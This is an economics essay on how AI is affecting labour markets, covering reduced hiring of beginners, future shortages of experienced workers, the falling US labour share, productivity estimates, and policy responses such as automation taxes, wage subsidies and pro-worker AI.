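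Slow hiring hurts people who need a job more than people who have one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since LLMs arrived, the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one have fallen more for American workers with high AI exposure than for other workers.

Beginners and experienced workers also know different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from mentors. A new accountant may know the tax rules, but an experienced one also knows which clients tend to forget to declare something. LLMs learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and experienced workers'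 employment grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. The result for young people disappears after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, because formal education and codified knowledge are almost indistinguishable in these data.

Rost and Stephany tested whether employers replace beginners because they are beginners or because of the tasks they do. In mid-2026, ZEW, the research centre behind the German survey of unfilled posts, sent questionnaires to the heads of firms in manufacturing and the information economy, and 1,435 replied. They imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity. A random half read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The other half read that it suited beginners but required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. They all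 then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

The average rating was 3.2 for standardised work, just above the middle of the scale, and 0.54 points lower for complex work. If firms needed fewer beginners simply because AI makes every beginner faster, the kind of task should have made little difference. Managers also wanted a person to check the AI's output for both kinds of work, with an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and 0.15 points higher for complex work.

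Firms that had found it hard to recruit beginners were not detectably more willing to use AI instead. The estimate was slightly positive for recruits with vocational training and slightly negative for graduates, and both could be due to chance. Willingness was far more closely related to how much AI a firm already used. Each additional kind of AI in use, out of six, went with a rating 0.26 points higher. This counts against the idea that shortages push firms towards AI, but it does not refute the earlier German finding that firms with unfilled posts adopted AI more often. Rost and Stephany assigned tasks at random but could not do the same with shortages, and a manager's answer about an imaginary vacancy may differ from what the firm does.

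Before reading the scenario, managers had also predicted how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect, but 31 per cent expected to hire fewer beginners and 5.5 per cent expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the figures were 25 per cent and 10 per cent. The researchers had predicted that AI would increase demand for experienced workers, but on balance these managers expected it to fall, though by less than demand for beginners.

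### Where future experienced workers will come from

A beginner often costs an employer more than he or she produces at first. The employer accepts this because some beginners become experienced workers who are worth more than their pay. Lambert and Schindler put this into a formula for what hiring a junior is worth to a firm:

value of a junior = (output − cost of supervision − wage + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

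λ (lambda) is the rate at which juniors become seniors each year, δ (delta) is the rate at which they leave, and r is the interest rate. Lambert and Schindler use the formula to study remote work, but it applies equally well to AI. In the invented figures below, amounts are in thousands a year, δ is 0.20 and r is 0.05.

| Situation | Output minus supervision | Wage | λ | Value of a senior | Value of a junior |
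|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 40 | 50 | 0.25 | 100 | 30 |
| Remote work slows learning | 40 | 50 | 0.15 | 100 | 12.5 |
| AI does part of the junior's work | 30 | 50 | 0.25 | 100 | 10 |
| The same, but juniors accept lower pay | 30 | 40 | 0.25 | 100 | 30 |
| The same, but AI also makes seniors more valuable | 30 | 50 | 0.25 | 140 | 30 |
| AI only helps juniors learn faster | 40 | 50 | 0.35 | 100 | 41.7 |

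In the first row, the firm loses 10 a year on the junior, but the prospect of gaining a senior adds 25. That leaves 15, which divided by 0.50 gives 30. In Lambert and Schindler's model, each extra recruit is harder to find than the last, so hiring is proportional to the final column. In this example, AI that replaces a quarter of what a junior contributes would cut junior hiring by two-thirds, because the firm gained only a little from each junior before.

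*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models an exchange in which beginners do routine work for modest wages in return for training. AI that does the routine work reduces what beginners can offer, while AI that helps experts makes becoming one more rewarding. Training survives if the second effect is strong enough. The table shows the two cases in separate rows, one where AI takes part of the junior's work and one where it also makes seniors more valuable. Lower starting pay could also preserve training, but minimum wages and living costs limit how far pay can fall, and in the ADP data starting pay has not fallen in exposed occupations compared with others.

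In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), firms automate more entry-level work than is good for the economy. Output rises at first, but fewer young people learn from experienced colleagues, so the next generation is less skilled and growth slows. Firms automate too much because when a beginner they have trained leaves, another employer gets the benefit. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by Pallais (2014) that found a related problem. The first employer to hire an inexperienced worker pays to reveal what that worker can do, and other employers then use that information.

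Hiring fewer beginners would reduce the number of experienced workers slowly. Suppose a profession recruits 100 beginners a year, half of them leave within five years, and the rest work for another 30. It then has about 1,500 experienced members. If recruitment falls to 80 a year for ten years and then recovers, the profession gains 40 experienced workers instead of 50 from each of those years' recruits. Fifteen years after the cuts began, it would be 100 people short, or about 7 per cent. It would stay short for another two decades unless it found people elsewhere. For cuts that began in 2023, the shortage would be at its worst in the late 2030s, after the decade in which Ruggles expects the American labour force to stop growing.

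None of the studies cited here has observed such a shortage yet. The payroll data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release, and most of the people firms did not hire in that time would still be juniors today. Meng and Chen, like most of the other researchers, had no information about training.

AI could also make up for some of the lost training. The American support agents who used an AI assistant reached the standard of more experienced colleagues within two months (the faster learning in the table's last row). But they learned on the job, so the benefit depends on firms continuing to hire beginners. The forecast of a later shortage is also based on employers needing as many experienced people in 15 years as they do now. If AI can do their work too, fewer experts may be enough, and the people harmed most will be those who never got a first job.

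## Who gains when AI raises output per worker?

Higher output per worker makes a country richer on average, but the extra income can go to customers, owners, staff or the company that sells the AI. American workers' share of national income is at a record low. Most of the fall came before firms had LLMs, and there is little evidence so far that AI caused the rest.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

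*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways that technology affects the demand for workers. Machines take over tasks that people did, which lowers the demand for labour. They make production cheaper, so firms sell more or customers have money left for other things, which raises the demand for people in tasks that machines don't do. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines. Only new tasks are certain to raise the labour share, the part of income paid to workers.

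Suppose a company that processes insurance claims sells services worth 100 and pays 60 of that in wages. The remaining 40 covers profit and other costs. AI then takes over a fifth of the paid work, so the wage bill falls by 12, to 48. The AI costs 4, leaving a saving of 8. The table shows where the 8 could go.

| Who receives the saving | Customers pay | Staff get | AI supplier gets | Owners and other costs |
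|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Owners | 100 | 48 | 4 | 48 |
| Customers | 92 | 48 | 4 | 40 |
| Remaining staff | 100 | 56 | 4 | 40 |

Suppose a company uses AI to serve the same customers with four-fifths of its staff. Output per worker rises by a quarter, but even if the remaining staff received everything the company saves after paying for the AI, their average pay would rise by only a sixth. If competitors buy the same AI, they will probably force prices down and customers will gain. If the company has few competitors, its owners can keep the savings. Staff gain if they are hard to replace or have a strong union.

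Output must grow by a quarter, from 100 to 125, for the wage bill to return to 60. Workers would then earn as much in total as before, but the labour share would stay at 48 per cent, because each claim still takes only four-fifths of the paid work it used to.

Selling a quarter more is hard. If the company passes the whole saving on to customers, its price falls by 8 per cent, so sales must rise by about 3 per cent for every 1 per cent off the price. One company might manage this by taking customers from its competitors, whose staff would then lose work. Studies of single firms are therefore hard to interpret. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites French research by Aghion and colleagues (2025) showing that AI adoption can increase a firm's employment on average, though the effect depends on how the firm uses AI. This is good evidence that firms adopting AI need not employ fewer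 people, but it doesn't show that employment grew across their industries.

New tasks restore wages with less growth. If the company starts visiting flooded customers to help them claim, and sells this service for 20 and pays 16 of that in wages, its wage bill rises to 64 out of 120. The labour share recovers to 53 per cent because people do most of the new work.

New tasks have not kept pace with automation in recent decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their study because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks were created and productivity grew more slowly.

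### A vacant post and a lost job

Whether anybody loses when AI does a job depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a bookkeeping job pays 40,000 a year and produces work worth 55,000 to the employer, and AI can do the same work for 10,000, including the cost of checking it. The amounts in the table are in thousands.

| Situation | Value of the work | Bookkeeper's pay | AI supplier | Employer and customers |
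|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will take the post, no AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody will take the post, AI does it | 55 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| The employer hires a bookkeeper | 55 | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| AI does it and the employer hires nobody | 55 | 0 | 10 | 45 |

When nobody would have taken the post, AI creates a gain of 55 that would not otherwise have existed, and no worker loses a wage. Existing staff may still miss out on higher pay, because an employer who cannot fill a post may have to pay everyone more. AI removes that pressure, as the tomato harvester did for California's growers.

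If the employer would otherwise have hired a bookkeeper, using AI instead does not raise output. The employer gains 30 and the AI supplier 10, both out of the 40 the bookkeeper would have earned. The country gains only if the bookkeeper finds other work. If that job pays 32, the bookkeeper is still 8 worse off, but the country has the output of the new job as well as the bookkeeping.

Someone who misses out on a job because of AI may never learn that the job existed. Employees who lose their jobs to AI can often claim redundancy pay or ask a union for help, but a graduate who was never hired can do neither. In the United States, unemployment insurance depends on earlier earnings, so first-time job seekers usually get nothing. Parents and taxpayers then bear part of the cost.

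The two rows with AI are identical, so an economist could not tell from the employer's accounts alone which case had occurred. In both cases, the labour share is lower than if the employer had hired somebody. A falling labour share is therefore not enough to show that AI has taken anybody's job.

### Workers' share of American income

The labour share in American businesses outside farming was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). Across the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that year is on course to be the only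 one since 1929 in which they came to less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

Labour's share of income falls when output per hour grows faster than pay after inflation. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by 0.7 per cent. Owners have done better than workers, with corporate profits rising by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information.

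The labour share hides differences among workers because it counts a chief executive's salary as well as a cleaner's wage. The economics newsletter econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the share could rise because the highest earners did better while low earners fell behind.

AI cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share. Phillips's data show the share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least seven of the 11 points lost since 2000 were lost long before firms had LLMs. The New York Fed (2026) found that during the fall since the pandemic, the share moved with the business cycle and with shifts of activity within the economy in much the same way as in earlier falls.

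Part of the latest fall in labour's share may also come from how economists measure it. Haver Analytics, a data company, removed taxes on production and imports from the total because they go to the government rather than to workers or owners. On that basis the share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, and the further fall many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026.

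### How much of the productivity growth comes from AI?

American productivity growth does not yet show that AI has transformed workplaces. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the gains so far predate AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) found no strong evidence of a lasting change in productivity growth, but noted that the signals were also mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity surged.

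Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but this accounted for little of the national improvement. A few industries produced most of the gains. According to the chart in their Kansas City Fed bulletin, industries that make up roughly 64 per cent of the economy contributed nothing on balance.

A shortage of workers can raise average productivity without anybody producing more. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, points out that tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low. If 90 office workers produce 100 each and ten farm workers produce 40 each, the average is 94. If the farm workers leave, the average rises to 100 but the country produces less, so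 there is no gain to share.

Estimates of how much AI will add to productivity growth vary widely. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that most private-sector economists expect an extra 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to 1.0 to 1.2 in early 2026. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic figures. But AI has improved a great deal since then, so the low estimates could also prove wrong.

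Pay in other rich countries does not follow the American pattern. The OECD reports that real wages grew by 2.2 per cent on average in the year to early 2026, down from 2.7 per cent a year earlier. They were still below their early 2021 level in a third of member countries, mainly because of the inflation of 2021 and 2022, when profits rose faster than wages. Since then, labour costs per unit of output have risen faster than profits per unit in most OECD countries. The lowest-paid workers have kept up with prices better than middle earners because governments raised minimum wages. If AI were already moving income from workers to owners everywhere, wages would probably not be catching up.

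### Who gains from selling and using AI

In the insurance example, the AI supplier charges 4 for work that used to cost 12. If many suppliers compete, the price might fall to 1, leaving 11 for the company, its staff and its customers. A supplier without competitors could charge almost 12 and keep nearly the whole gain.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes two possibilities. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, small firms can use the best systems and many people gain. But AI needs huge amounts of data and computing power, and companies can use it to improve their own AI, so a few companies may pull far ahead. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, says their owners might then receive most of the returns. He presents this as a scenario, not a prediction. In November he said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers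 so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

A supplier gains less than its revenue because part of the 4 pays for chips, electricity and data centres. If it charges less than its costs, as may happen during a price war, its investors pay for some of the customers' gain.

Gains that go to owners reach few households. Barr reports that the richest tenth of American households hold 59 per cent of the country's wealth, while the poorer half holds less than 3 per cent. If the insurance company's shares were divided the same way, the richest tenth would receive 4.7 of the 8 and the poorer half less than 0.25.

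Workers can also gain by using AI. In one experiment that Barr cites, professionals finished writing and analysis tasks 40 per cent faster with AI and did them better, and the weakest improved most. But workers with graduate degrees are more than four times as likely to use AI as those with no more than a high school education. Higher output has not yet raised pay much in the Danish records or the American payrolls. A long labour shortage might raise pay more than AI does, as wages grew faster in the American localities where birth rates had been low.

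Large firms can already pay for automation more easily than other firms, and they may also get better AI. If they do, Barr expects the productivity gap to widen steadily.

If the insurance company is in Peru and buys its AI from California, the supplier's 4 goes abroad and Peruvians collect 96 of the original 100: 48 in wages and 48 for owners, customers and other costs. Peru is then poorer unless the displaced workers produce at least 4 in other jobs. If the AI does work that nobody in Peru would have done, the country gains even after paying the supplier. A country that imports AI therefore has more to gain from it when workers are scarce than when many are jobless.

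### Do firms automate more than is good for them?

Workers who lose their pay spend less, so other firms lose sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that this leads competing firms to automate so much that even their owners end up worse off.

In their model, several identical firms each decide what share of their work to give to AI. The saving on each task is s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Connecting AI to each further task is harder than the last, and k measures how quickly that cost rises. Each displaced worker spends less, and ℓ is the amount that the firms together lose in sales as a result. With N firms, each bears only ℓ ÷ N of the loss its own decision causes, and its competitors bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates this share of its work:

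α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

If the firms could act together, they would count the whole loss and choose (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI costs 30, so s is 70. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income from new jobs or benefits. Each displaced worker therefore spends 35 less on these products, so ℓ is 35. The table assumes that k is 140.

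| Number of firms | Lost sales that each firm counts | Share of work automated | Gain in profit per original worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 25% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 37.5% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 47.5% | 0.8 |
| Very many | almost 0 | 50% | 0 |

When there are very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for them all, and half the workers lose their jobs. Profits are no higher than if nobody had automated. A firm cannot avoid this by holding back, because its competitors' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would give up its own savings from automation. Better AI makes the problem worse, since each firm hopes to gain customers from the others but none gains any.

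The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on several assumptions, including that displaced workers recover only 30 per cent of their income. Among young Americans in the ADP payrolls, growth in other occupations made up for about two-thirds of the jobs lost in exposed ones. If displaced workers recovered two-thirds of their income, the best share to automate for all firms together would rise from 25 to 38 per cent, and firms would exceed the best level by about a third instead of by 100 per cent.

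The model also assumes at first that owners spend nothing on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains if owners spend, but it must shrink as they spend more. Owners and AI suppliers also invest, for example in data centres, which pays builders and engineers. When spending falls across the economy, a central bank can usually support it by cutting interest rates, but the basic model has no central bank.

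A less obvious assumption in the basic version is that the firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so lower spending only makes their products cheaper. The paper measures the loss by adding up profits and wages, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices.

There is little evidence that the trap is already under way. The paper cites Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and gave AI as the reason. But American employment has not collapsed, and firms' profits jumped by 9 per cent in a quarter, which would not have happened if their customers were running out of money. The trap is a risk if layoffs become much more common.

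The model also doesn't apply to jobs that nobody would have taken, because no worker loses income and so no firm loses a customer. Its argument for restraint is about AI that replaces people, and would largely disappear in an economy where AI mostly filled vacancies.

### When AI spreads faster than people can retrain

Levy Yeyati's model holds the final amount of automation constant and changes only how quickly it happens. In a hypothetical town, 500 people will lose their work and the local college can retrain 100 a year. If the job losses are spread over ten years, 50 people need retraining each year and nobody waits. If they happen over two years, 300 people are still waiting when the layoffs end, and the last of them wait three more years. Some give up and leave the labour force for disability benefits or early retirement.

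He compares a transition in which AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual use with one that takes 4.4 years. Retraining capacity is 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, enough for the busiest year of the slow transition. In the fast one, displacement peaks at more than three times that rate. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force is 8 per cent in the slow transition and 26 per cent in the fast one.

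Each displaced worker also lengthens the queue for others. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displacement costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Because the employer does not bear this cost, it can profit from automating early even when waiting would be better for the country.

The faster transition is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises productivity by at least 7.2 per cent, counting the value of free time to people who stop working, or 12 per cent counting output alone. If AI adds 0.3 points to growth each year, the top of the range that BMO reports from most economists, reaching 7.2 per cent would take 24 years. At the rate Anthropic estimates, it would take about seven. People who expect AI to be powerful therefore have a stronger case for adopting it quickly, although they also have the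 most reason to worry about the queue.

The OECD (2026) provides some evidence for the mechanism, finding that local labour markets adjust to trade and new technology mainly as people enter and leave employment, and less as they move between industries or regions. But Levy Yeyati assumes the same retraining capacity in both transitions, while a government facing a long queue for retraining would probably add places. Many people also change occupation without formal training, and AI may help them learn, as it helped the American support agents.

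The model also covers people who lose jobs, whereas firms in exposed occupations have mostly stopped hiring beginners. A 22-year-old cannot retire early and usually takes a different job or stays in education. The queue matters more if firms begin to dismiss experienced workers, whose skills are hard to use elsewhere.

### Taxes and subsidies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies in their model and found that only a tax on automation removes the excess automation. The tax should equal the lost sales that each firm imposes on the others. In the example with ten firms, it is 31.5 for each worker replaced, which is more than the AI costs. The revenue could pay for retraining, which would help displaced workers earn more and reduce the tax needed later.

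The right tax rate is hard to know, and it would fall to 15 if displaced workers recovered two-thirds of their income. A small tax might achieve nothing, because AI that does an hour's work for 0.2 would still be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country even if a tax doubled its price. The government would also have to decide what counts as automation when a clerk rewrites half of a letter that AI drafted. Worst of all, a tax on every automated task would fall on employers who use AI to fill posts that nobody wants. Exempting them would be difficult, because any employer could advertise a post at low pay and report that nobody suitable had applied.

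Wage subsidies make it cheaper to employ people without making AI more expensive. In the earlier example, AI that did part of a junior's work cut the junior's value to the firm from 30,000 to 10,000. A subsidy of 10,000 a year for each junior would restore that value. If firms hire 100 juniors with the subsidy and would have hired 33 without it, the government pays for all 100 to gain 67 jobs, or about 15,000 a year for each extra job.

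That calculation assumes that the extra juniors do not take jobs from anybody else. Levy Yeyati cites Crépon and colleagues (2013), who found that helping some job seekers can come partly at the expense of others competing for the same jobs. Subsidies are therefore likely to do most good where employers would otherwise leave posts empty. They also work only if cost is what stops firms from hiring beginners, because firms with no work for beginners will not hire them even at a discount.

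An apprentice accepts lower pay in return for training, which lowers the employer's costs at the young person's expense. The main advantage of apprenticeships is that they can lead people into nursing, construction and other work where employers are short of staff and AI can do little. Levy Yeyati cites evidence from Hyman and colleagues (2025) that formal retraining can help workers exposed to AI move to other jobs, which is encouraging, though the people studied had already worked. The case for office apprenticeships is weaker, because an employer has to believe that it will still need experienced accountants in ten years and that the apprentice will not leave for a competitor after qualifying. A public contribution to training costs would address the worry about apprentices leaving, but not the worry about future demand for accountants.

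### Public shares in AI profits

If AI moves income from wages to profits, governments could give everybody a share of the profits. A public fund that received a tenth of the insurance company's gain of 8 and paid it out equally would give the poorer half of households 0.4, compared with 0.24 from the shares they own now. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since the 1980s, so the idea is practical, but oil is easier to value than the profits of companies that may lose their lead within a year.

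A fund that owned only AI suppliers would also be a poor way to share gains if competition kept the price of AI low, since most of the gains would then go to customers and other firms. It would pay out most in Barr's other scenario, where a few suppliers dominate. Governments don't know which will happen, so a fund with shares in all kinds of companies would be safer.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, taxes on capital income and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, do not change how much firms automate. Giving workers shares in their firms removes only part of the excess automation. These ways of sharing profits could still be worthwhile because they help people who lose income. They would do less for a young person who wants a career, since the payments would not teach them a trade.

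### AI that makes workers more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) favour changing the technology itself. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, and compare two imaginary tools for aircraft repair, both of which might cut the cost of a repair. The first guides untrained people through each repair, so an airline no longer needs qualified mechanics and their skills lose value. The second suggests tests, completes paperwork and draws on thousands of past cases, but only a trained mechanic can use it well, so mechanics' skills become more valuable.

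They divide new technology into five kinds. It can make workers more productive, make equipment more productive, automate tasks, let less skilled people do expert work, or create new tasks for people. They consider only the last kind clearly good for workers. For example, the assistant at the American software company helped beginners most, but an employer who can get expert results from a beginner has less reason to pay an expert more.

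Acemoglu and colleagues think companies build too little pro-worker AI because automation is more profitable for them and because much of the industry's highest goal is to build machines that surpass people. They consider nine policies, including public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, more competition, legal protection for workers' expertise against companies that copy it, and looser licensing rules. Looser rules could help employers fill some of their vacancies, at some risk to the patients and customers whom licences protect.

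The best evidence for subsidising automation comes from Japanese nursing homes that hired more people after buying subsidised robots. But those robots could do only part of the job, and the homes were short of staff. A subsidy for AI might have a very different effect in an office with hundreds of applicants for every post.

The proposal's weak point is that the same AI can often either assist workers or replace them. An LLM that advises a mechanic in 2026 may be able to do everything but the physical work by 2028, and a government that paid for it as an assistant could not easily stop an airline from using it as a replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will usually work better as a collaborator, because it makes unpredictable mistakes and an automatic system has to be almost flawless. This argument was more convincing when AI was less reliable. It is still strong for nurses,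 teachers and electricians, who have to be physically present, but weaker for the office jobs that many unemployed graduates want.
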